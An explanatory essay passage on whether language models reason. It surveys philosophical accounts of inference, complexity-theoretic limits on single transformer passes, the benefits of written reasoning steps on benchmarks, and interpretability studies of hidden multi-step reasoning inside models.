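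Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote the survey, has proposed a lower bound for inference that animals without language could meet. On his account, a thinker needs neither sentence-like thoughts nor logical rules. An animal can make a practical inference by judging how similar things are, using something like a mental map and rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. Millière and Buckner explain that to meet this minimum, a language model would need general procedures that respond to the structure of its internal representations, not just memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

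Melis describes a 2004 experiment that shows why someone might want such an account. Josep Call showed apes two empty cups, hid them behind a screen, and put a reward in one. He then removed the screen and showed the apes that one cup was empty. Many immediately chose the other. This looks like the inference about the keys, but the apes may have updated a mental picture without any grasp of "or" and "not". If so, an account that requires logical rules would exclude them, however sensible their choice. But a lower bound comes close to counting association as reasoning. An image classifier also sorts new cases by their similarity to old ones, and anyone who wanted to exclude it would have to say how much structure a procedure must respond to.

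### Exact rules and the single step

Computer scientists need a definition they can apply to a program. *What is AI reasoning?* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026) offers one, defining reasoning as a process of selecting and applying rules that update the reasoner's beliefs in light of its earlier beliefs and current evidence. Their definition requires the reasoner to apply each rule exactly, not partly or only some of the time.

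Let *B* stand for the beliefs, *E* for the evidence and *R* for the set of rules. Together these make up the reasoner's state, and the subscript *t* counts the steps. Each step has two parts:

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *r*(*B*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

*R*ₜ₊₁ = *m*(*R*ₜ, *B*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁)

The rule *r* produces new beliefs. The "meta rule" *m* produces a new set of rules or leaves the old set unchanged. A step is valid if it comes from applying one of the current rules to the current state, and sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules are also true. The reasoner can choose its rules well, badly or at random without affecting validity, and it can learn them from data.

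In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Lawrence and Maasch say they want a definition of this kind because they think researchers too often treat a high test score as proof of reasoning, when a system could have found the answers by memory or guesswork. They use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that talks like a reasoner but lacks a valid internal process.

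The definition has seven components and allows a process with only one step (*T* = 1). The table shows how it applies to the division program and the prime classifier.

| Component | Meaning | Division program on 391 | Prime classifier on 391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | One or more steps | 16 divisions, by 2 up to 17 | One forward pass |
| Goal | The outcome sought, often written as a stopping rule | Stop at a divisor, or when none is possible | Stop after one pass |
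| Rules | What takes one state to the next | Divide by the next number and check the remainder | The boundary that the network learned between primes and other numbers |
| Evidence | Information from outside | The number 391 | The number 391 |
| Prior beliefs | Results of earlier steps, or starting assumptions | "No divisor so far" | A blank |
| Current beliefs | The result of the latest step | "17 divides 391" | "Prime" or "not prime" |
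| Evolving states | Beliefs, evidence and rules, updated at each step | Changes with each division | Changes once |

The classifier has an entry in every row. The weakest is the blank for prior beliefs, but Lawrence and Maasch allow a reasoner to start with beliefs set by convention. They also list decision boundaries among the possible rules. The classifier therefore meets their definition with *T* = 1, although their phrase "sequences of rules" suggests that they mainly had longer processes in mind.

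The demand for exactness excludes the classifier only if someone first names the rule. The classifier that Lee and Kim trained applies the rule "whatever this network computes" exactly every time, but it fails to apply the rule "a number is prime when only 1 and itself divide it", since it called most products of two primes prime. Every program follows its own function exactly, so if that function counts as the rule, no program could be a reasoning zombie. Lawrence and Maasch ask researchers to map the definition to their own problem before measuring anything. That could settle the rule in a particular study, but the general definition leaves it open.

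Requiring at least two steps wouldn't help much. In a classifier with twenty layers, each layer passes its result to the next, so one can describe the classifier as taking twenty steps. One can also describe the division program as a single rule that turns 391 into "not prime". The number of steps depends on the description, and choosing the right description takes some knowledge of how the system works. Hinton tried to make that choice by asking whether parts of the network change their role during the inference. A minimum of two steps would also exclude the inference about the keys.

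### The accounts applied to hard cases

Philosophers test such accounts against standard hard cases. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a giant table of every possible exchange. In the philosophers' version of the job, a chicken-sexer sorts day-old chicks into male and female by sight without being able to say how she knows. A mathematician might see at once that 391 is 17 × 23.

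In the table, "depends" means the answer depends on what happens inside the system, and "doubtful" means it depends on whether a language model has beliefs.

| Account | Giant lookup table | Pocket calculator | Theorem prover | Chicken-sexer | Mathematician | Language model, no written steps | Language model, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | No | Depends | Yes | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
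| Boghossian | No | No | No | No | Depends | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Mercier and Sperber | No | No | In part | No | No | No | Depends |
| Broome | No | No | No | No | Depends | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | No | No | Yes | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Shea | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Buckner | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Depends | Depends |
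| Lawrence and Maasch, loosest reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Yes | Yes |

The calculator fails Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test because its rules are rules of arithmetic, not logic. The theorem prover passes if its formulas count as thoughts. It also produces proofs, which people can use as reasons, so it does part of what Mercier and Sperber call reasoning. Buckner was writing about animals that act in the world, so it is unclear whether either machine reasons on his account. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about people. On the loosest reading of their definition, with *T* = 1 and any function as a rule, even Block's machine reasons. No other account in the table has that result.

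### Disputes about words and disputes about mechanism

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is only about words by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. Engineers know exactly how the calculator adds, and followers of Shea and Boghossian would differ only over what to call it. The case of the chicken-sexer is similar. Everyone can agree that she sorts the chicks accurately and has no reasons to offer, but Mercier and Sperber would call this intuitive inference, while Boghossian would not call it inference.

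The argument over the toddler at the door is also partly verbal. Boghossian could call what she does "inference" in Mercier and Sperber's sense and keep "reasoning" for people who weigh reasons. Even if they agreed on these terms, he and Smithies could still disagree about whether a belief is knowledge when the believer could bring her reasons to mind but drew the conclusion without reflecting on them.

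A choice of words can also affect what engineers try to build. The abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, warns that philosophers may set too strict a standard for what counts as inference. It still recommends their richer notion to designers of AI agents, partly because it may help them build agents that better judge how far to trust their own conclusions.

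The entries marked "doubtful" depend on what counts as a belief and on facts about language models. Millière and Buckner describe tests of tools designed to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it represents a statement as true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that tools trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The tools had probably learned to detect some surface feature that correlated with truth in the training set. This means that a common way of looking for beliefs in language models is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the models lack beliefs.

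An entry of "depends" means that two people could agree on every definition and still disagree about the case. The mathematician may have remembered that 391 is 17 × 23. Or she may have noticed that it is 400 − 9, which is 20² − 3², and worked out the factors as 20 − 3 and 20 + 3 too quickly to be aware of it. She reaches the same answer either way, and she may not know which happened.

Researchers can look inside a network more directly. Wu and colleagues, in work that Millière and Buckner discuss, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to trace the values of variables through computer programs. By altering its internal activity, they found that it had learned a single procedure that worked whatever the variables and values were. Earlier in training it had relied on shallow rules of thumb. The procedure is general in Shea's sense, though the network learned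 it from a formal task, not from ordinary text. Kim and colleagues studied language models on syllogisms, short arguments such as "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". They found that a model can form a general mechanism for these too, but that its knowledge of the world can override the mechanism when a conclusion is hard to believe.

Even when a model writes out its steps, its answer may not depend on them. Melis adapts an example about Sam, a football fan who hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The premise supports the conclusion because the two teams had played each other that day. But Sam dislikes Real Madrid so much that she would have drawn the same conclusion from almost anything, so Melis doesn't count this as reasoning. A language model might likewise give the same answer after writing different steps, and Quanta Magazine's *Is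 AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that removing half of the steps can leave performance almost unchanged.

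## Which problems need many steps in sequence

The division program that tested 391 tried one divisor after another, but the problem doesn't require the divisions to be done in sequence. Eighteen people could each take one of the numbers from 2 to 19, divide 391 by their number at the same time, and say whether anything was left over. Somebody would then only have to check whether any division came out exactly.

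Other problems seem to need many steps in sequence. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank may depend on those before it, so extra helpers are of little use.

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations where each one needs the previous one's result. The program's 16 divisions have a serial depth of at least 16, while the eighteen people need only two stages. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits its serial depth. If some problems need more depth than that, a network can't solve them in a single pass, however much it has learned.

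### Circuits and complexity classes

Computer scientists study depth with circuits. A circuit is a set of gates connected without loops, where each gate takes in 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its one input. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

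Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem for inputs of any length takes a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates in its circuits grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve with these four gates. One example is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. A person might go through the string digit by digit, switching between "odd" and "even" at every 1, but a circuit can do it in four levels for a string of any length. A majority gate with some extra constant inputs can test whether at least *k* of the digits are 1, for any *k*. The first level runs this test for every *k* at once, and the other three use the results to work out whether the number of 1s is odd. Without majority gates,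 no family of constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can solve this problem.

Larger classes allow more depth, or set limits on an ordinary computer instead:

| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Polynomial size, constant depth, majority gates | Whether the number of 1s is odd |
| NC¹ | Polynomial size, depth proportional to log *n*, at most two inputs per gate | Combining a list of rearrangements of five objects |
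| L | A computer with working memory proportional to log *n* | Whether two points in a network of two-way links are connected |
| TC | Polynomial size, depth up to a fixed power of log *n*, majority gates | Whether everyone in two groups can pair off with a willing partner |
| P | A computer with running time up to a fixed power of *n* | What a given circuit outputs for a given input |

Each class contains all the problems in the classes above it. Most computer scientists believe that each also contains problems that the class above lacks, but nobody has proved it for any of them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) says it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals P.

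### The limit on one forward pass

Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can imitate transformers. In each transformer layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of numbers from other positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position. Averaging requires adding many numbers, which these circuits can do in constant depth, so one of them can imitate a layer. Because the number of layers is fixed, stacking the circuits still gives constant depth.

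William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a result they summarise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The result assumes that the network stores each value using a number of binary digits proportional to log *n*, which is about enough to record a position in the text.

Real models store numbers with a fixed number of digits, however long the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that this lowers the limit further, to what constant-depth circuits can do without majority gates. On long enough strings of 0s and 1s, a model with this limit can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd.

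### Ten rearrangements of five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row. A permutation is an instruction for rearranging them, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last one to the front". There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations. The task is to read a list of ten permutations and give the single one that has the same effect as carrying out all ten in order.

To find the combined effect of a list of ten permutations of five objects, a system could look up the answer in a table of every possible list. That table would need 120¹⁰ entries, or about 6 × 10²⁰, far too many to store. A table of the combined effect of any two permutations needs only 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A system that works in steps can get the answer by reusing this smaller table nine times, each time combining the result so far with the next permutation on the list.

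Some of these nine steps can happen at the same time. The system can combine the first permutation with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and so on. Ten permutations become five, then three, then two, then one. This takes the same nine look-ups but only four levels. A list of 1,000 permutations takes 10 levels, and a list of a million takes 20. The depth grows with the list, but far more slowly than one step per permutation.

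Constant-depth methods exist for three or four objects, but nobody knows one for five. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so a constant-depth method for it would yield one for every problem in NC¹. Therefore, no transformer can solve the five-object problem in one pass for lists of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

This proves very little for a list of ten, because the task needs only four levels and even small language models have more than twenty layers. The theorem also doesn't address whether training leads a network to use its layers this way.

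Li and colleagues tested the problem on small transformers trained from scratch. Without written steps, the transformers were usually right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Transformers that wrote down each intermediate permutation did well. In a third version, the researchers trained the network to give the intermediate permutations but didn't let it read them back, and it still failed. This suggests that the written steps helped because the network could use them as input, not just because they gave it more information during training.

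Li and colleagues also tested repeated squaring with remainders, where each squaring uses the last result. Starting from 3 and keeping only the remainder on division by 17 gives 3, 9, 13, 16, 1. A single-layer transformer could solve such problems perfectly when it wrote out the steps, while transformers that didn't write them out struggled. But the divisors were primes below 1,000, and a prime divisor allows shortcuts. Four squarings turn 3 into 3¹⁶, and Fermat's little theorem gives the remainder on division by 17 as 1 without any squaring. They acknowledge that their task doesn't exactly meet the conditions under which experts think repeated squaring is hard. The failure without written steps therefore shows that training didn't find a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the task has none.

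### How many written steps are enough

Written steps add serial depth because each pass can build on the tokens before it. Li and colleagues proved that with *T* written steps, a transformer can imitate any circuit of *T* gates, however deep. Their transformer writes the output of one gate at each step. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the text so far, and the small network in the layer computes the gate's output.

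Merrill and Sabharwal instead had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The transformer can't change earlier tokens, so to read a square of the tape it has to find what the machine last wrote there. It works out the machine's current position from the record of the machine's moves, then looks for the most recent earlier step at that position.

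The power of a transformer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little or nothing more: at most problems in L, and in some versions still only TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input, including the permutation problem, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
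| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because there are few possible texts of that length. With an input of 1,024 tokens and ten written steps, each a 0 or a 1, the model could write only 1,024 texts. A circuit can include a separate part for each text and check them all at once to find the one the model would have written. With 1,024 steps there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ texts, too many for any circuit of reasonable size.

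These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results use an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that for a large model, a number of steps that grows like a power of *n* would probably take too much computation to be practical.

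The steps in both proofs contain intermediate results. Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only a row of dots before answering and did no better than when it answered directly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) explains that a system can also gain sequential steps without writing anything, by running its layers repeatedly.

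### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues think many of the problems people want AI to solve, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems change, need a lot of sequential computation. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on these problems requires more sequential computation, and that more parallel computation, such as making a network wider or running many copies at once, won't be enough.

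Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it belongs to TC and inherently serial if it doesn't. This makes the permutation problem parallel, because the depth needed to solve it grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. There may therefore be many problems that a single pass can't solve but that they count as parallel.

One of their examples is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by a simple rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. The cell becomes 0 if all three were 1, if all three were 0, or if only the left neighbour was 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. A long enough row can imitate any computer program. Predicting a cell many rows later is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

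Liu and colleagues go too far in inferring that one has to simulate every row, "without shortcuts". The value of a cell five rows later depends on only 11 cells in the current row, so one can use a table with 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries to advance five rows at a time. P-completeness makes it unlikely that anyone can reduce the depth to a power of log *n*, but it doesn't rule out smaller reductions.

Colliding bodies are a similar case. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a computer made only of billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other. Anyone who could quickly predict the final positions of such balls could quickly predict the result of a computation. Liu and colleagues suggest this may help explain why video generators often break the laws of physics. If a ball rolls behind a wall and the model doesn't keep track of it, the model later has to reconstruct every collision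 since the ball disappeared.

Their case for mathematics questions is weaker. They observe that a school word problem is a set of calculations, some of which depend on the results of others, so solving one resembles evaluating a circuit, which is a P-complete problem. But P-completeness applies to problems whose size can grow without limit, and the problems in GSM8K, the collection they discuss, take two to eight steps.

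Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on diffusion models, which generate most AI images and video. A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs a network many times in sequence, often hundreds, removing a little of the noise each time. If the network itself is limited to TC⁰ and the answer has a fixed size, even an infinite number of rounds doesn't take the model beyond TC⁰. This is because the output converges quickly. A fixed number of rounds gets close enough to the final result whatever the length of the input, and a fixed number of constant-depth computations still has constant depth.

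Experiments that Liu and colleagues cite fit this result. Image quality stopped improving at about 300 rounds, and a language model did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. The theorem doesn't apply if the answer gets longer as the problem gets larger, so it may not limit a diffusion model that writes out long working. It also assumes that training has taught the network to remove noise well.

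### One long chain or many short ones

A model with a budget of 10,000 tokens could write one long chain of thought, or write a hundred short ones and take a vote among their answers. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares these strategies on a problem about a network of points and links that has two separate parts. The model sees a shuffled list of the links and has to say which of two target points is connected to a starting point.

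A single chain of thought can provably solve the problem if its length may grow polynomially with the number of points. If each chain has constant length, a majority vote over polynomially many of them is barely better than a coin toss. Short chains add only constant depth, and a single majority gate can compute the vote, so the whole procedure stays within TC⁰. The proof assumes that some problem in L lies outside TC⁰.

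Chains of constant length are an extreme case. To study longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. If the network is two separate paths of 10 links each, nine lookups are always enough to find the answer, but a method that uses four or fewer is right exactly half of the time.

Mirtaheri and colleagues then considered networks with a series of junctions, where the explorer has to choose a short or a long route to the next junction. A short chain runs out of steps unless it makes enough lucky choices. If it had to guess correctly at 10 junctions in a row, with two options at each, it would succeed once in 1,024 attempts, and at 20 junctions about once in a million. They proved that the number of short chains needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions, while a single chain that is only somewhat longer almost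 always succeeds.

The exponential result is for the simplified model and may not hold for transformers, which might find ways to take in more than one point at a time. The experiments support it to some extent. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and small transformers trained on the task. For both, within a certain range of chain lengths, slightly shortening the chains meant that many more of them were needed to reach the same accuracy.

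Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern from a study by Aggarwal and Welleck on mathematics benchmarks, in which longer chains consistently beat votes over shorter ones. This is useful evidence because the two strategies used the same total number of tokens and differed in how much of the work was sequential.

### Direct answers and written steps on benchmarks

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested whether serial depth predicts where written steps help on ordinary benchmarks. The three language models were Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model had to answer directly in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could write up to 2,048 tokens of working in the other. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers without and then with written steps.

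| Benchmark | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

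Written steps made a very large difference in mathematics and almost none on the two sets of knowledge questions. Before the study, Kurtulush had predicted that they would not help on knowledge questions and might hurt, but found no significant harm. With written steps, the smallest Qwen model did much worse on HumanEval and the largest did much better. Kurtulush does not explain the drop, but notes that the direct condition on HumanEval allowed 256 tokens to leave room for a program.

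Comparing problems within a single benchmark is more informative, because the questions are of the same kind. On GSM8K, Kurtulush counted the calculations in each reference solution. Without writing out steps, Qwen-32B correctly answered 54.2% of the problems that needed one calculation, but only 18.0% of those that needed four to six. With written steps, the scores were 97.9% and 91.5%. Of the 14 problems that needed seven or more calculations, it solved one without written steps and 13 with them.

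The models might have memorised some answers from their training text, so Kurtulush repeated the test with different names and numbers in the word problems. The gap between the two conditions remained between 59 and 66 percentage points for every model. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

The link to complexity classes is much looser. Kurtulush labelled GSM8K and MATH "P-complete" and the knowledge questions "TC⁰", but a finite set of questions doesn't belong to a complexity class. The labels came from matching each benchmark to one elementary type of problem. When another language model classified questions individually, its agreement with these labels was 0.293, against a target of 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kurtulush replies that the hypotheses depend only on depth, which relabelling often leaves unchanged. For HumanEval, though,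 the other model's usual label implied a greater depth than the original label did.

The study is also limited to models from 2024, none of which was a reasoning model. Their training data may have included MMLU and ARC questions, which would raise their direct scores and leave little room for written steps to help. A model that writes more also does more computation in total, so the study can't show whether any gain comes from the extra computation or from working in sequence.

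Kurtulush summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which covered more than 100 papers and included tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chains of thought helped mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, 95% of the total improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This also fits the idea that written steps help when one result feeds into the next, but it doesn't measure how many steps a problem needs in sequence. Writing may help with exact symbols for other reasons, such as preventing slips.

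The theorems can't explain the gap on GSM8K by themselves. Qwen-7B has 28 layers, and the problems need eight calculations at most. Even at three layers per calculation, the network would have enough depth. It seems more likely that the network hadn't learned to carry out such a sequence within one pass, which might change with different training.

### What remains unproved

The limits on a single pass apply to the worst case and to inputs that can grow without bound. A network could still solve nearly all the instances people care about while failing on rare ones, or solve every instance up to some practical length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate answer may often be good enough.

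Most of the limits also depend on separations between classes that nobody has proved. If TC⁰ turned out to equal P, a wide enough transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve every problem in P in one pass. One result avoids this assumption. According to Kurtulush, Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with *L* layers can't perform a certain chain of *L* dependent look-ups when

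*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

Here *H* is the number of attention units in each layer, *d* is how many numbers each unit handles, *p* is the number of binary digits per number, and *n* is the length of the prompt. For Qwen-7B the left side is 57,344, so the theorem would apply only to prompts of about 10^(10³⁴) tokens or more, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

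Kolaitis and Sengupta described the question of TC⁰ and P as open in August 2026, and AI systems have since settled many neighbouring questions. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) picks out one proof in *Open No More*, which shows that random choices add nothing to what a computer with logarithmic memory can do. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, in the algebraic version, computing certain polynomials takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications.

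None of these results separates TC⁰ from NC¹, L or P. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) now expects a proof that P ≠ NP before long, but even that would leave open whether TC⁰ equals P.

Researchers also sometimes find parallel methods for problems that seemed to lack them. In June 2026, five researchers showed how to pair off the members of two groups with willing partners in time that grows only as a power of log *n*, using many processors at once. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that the question had been open since the 1980s, although fast parallel methods that relied on random choices already existed. Nobody has found a fast parallel method for a P-complete problem such as Rule 110, and finding one would show that every problem in P has one.

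## Hidden steps inside a single pass

The limits on depth still allow short chains of reasoning inside a forward pass. A language model with dozens of layers could compute an intermediate result in its lower layers and use it in its upper ones. If language models do this, then premise 2, that such a system forms no intermediate conclusions it can inspect, reuse or revise, is at least partly false. To find out, researchers have to look at the network's internal activity, the numbers its units compute between input and output.

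### Reading the activity and changing it

In probing, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a fact about the input from a network's internal activity. To find out whether a middle layer of the prime classifier registers divisibility by 3, a researcher could record the layer's activity for thousands of numbers, train a probe to tell multiples of 3 from the rest, and test it on new numbers. If the probe does well, the layer's activity contains information about divisibility by 3.

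Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it, since it may be a by-product with no effect on the output. A complicated probe could do the division itself, using traces of the original number left in the network's activity, so researchers usually keep their probes simple.

A researcher can test whether a classifier uses the information a probe finds by changing the classifier's activity partway through a pass and watching the output. Suppose the classifier wrongly calls 391 prime. The researcher shifts its activity until the probe's reading changes to "multiple of 3". If the classifier then switches to "not prime", its verdict depends on that information.

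Millière and Buckner hold that activity in a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. They cite an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased from a language model's activity the information about whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model got worse at choosing a verb form that agreed with the subject.

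### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known evidence of a hidden step comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted it with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

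Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

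They then tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the state features should not have produced California's capital.

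The model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, and both routes contributed to the answer. So a single answer can be partly memorised and partly worked out.

In mental addition, Lindsey and colleagues found something closer to two parallel calculations than a chain. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it must end in 5. Neither result depends on the other, and together they give 95.

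The last-digit features also appeared in texts that contain no sum. When the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, the same features for "6 + 9" helped produce 1995. Replacing them with features for "9 + 9" changed the prediction to 1998. To evaluate (4 + 5) × 3, the model computed the 9 internally and used it to get 27. Later layers reuse these intermediate results, contrary to premise 2.

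The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the examples they published are ones where it worked. These examples show that hidden steps occur in a commercial model, but not how often.

### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

Real facts are awkward for this kind of research because training text may already contain the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore invented 693 sets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and fine-tuned (further trained) four existing language models on them. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the combined question of where the person's spouse was born, so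 that the models could learn to answer it. The test used the other 243 sets.

The models could recall each fact separately, and they did well at working out where Russ's spouse was born when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The order of the layers doesn't seem to fully explain the failures. If a network stores the marriage in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the pass has already passed layer 10 when it retrieves Hay's name, too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have got about half of the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the lower layers on marriages and only the higher ones on birthplaces, and the models still failed.

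The failure depended on how the models had learned the facts. When both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt, a model could sometimes combine them. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with one it already knew. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%, which is low, but the models couldn't have memorised the answers because the people were invented.

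Balesni and colleagues suspected that a model represents "Hay" in one form when it is about to output the name and in another when it uses the name to look something up. Two later experiments support this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts. The training data included each fact on its own, but only some of the possible two-step questions. The model learned to answer new questions if their second fact had been the second step of a training question, but it failed on nearly all others. The lower layers found the right connecting item in both cases. But when a fact had appeared only on its own in training, the lower layers had always done the whole look-up, and the upper layers had learned only to turn the result into an output.

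Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found the same problem in full-sized models and partly repaired it. Shi taught models changed facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship, and then asked for that country's head of state. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could state the new country almost every time but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly, often naming the country instead. Shi then took the activity that the original model produces when it reads the country's name and inserted it at the point in the question that describes the country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from between 21% and 28% to about 55%, with smaller gains for two other models.

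So the models could still do the second look-up, but fine-tuning had left them with the wrong input for it. When Shi trained Qwen2.5 to store new facts in the form that the look-up uses, it got 71% of the questions right, compared with 54% on the same chains with its original facts. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence that a single pass can't combine facts in general.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee the ability either. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 networks with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them a simple test. The prompt contained three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the network had to give Bob's year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of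 unrelated text. These networks were trained only to predict text, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of simple reasoning, starting early in training.

### Longer chains in larger models

Much larger commercial models can do more. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts to make memorised answers unlikely. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

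Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step ones correctly without writing anything first. The older GPT-4 never got above 10% on two steps. On four steps, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported and raised the scores.

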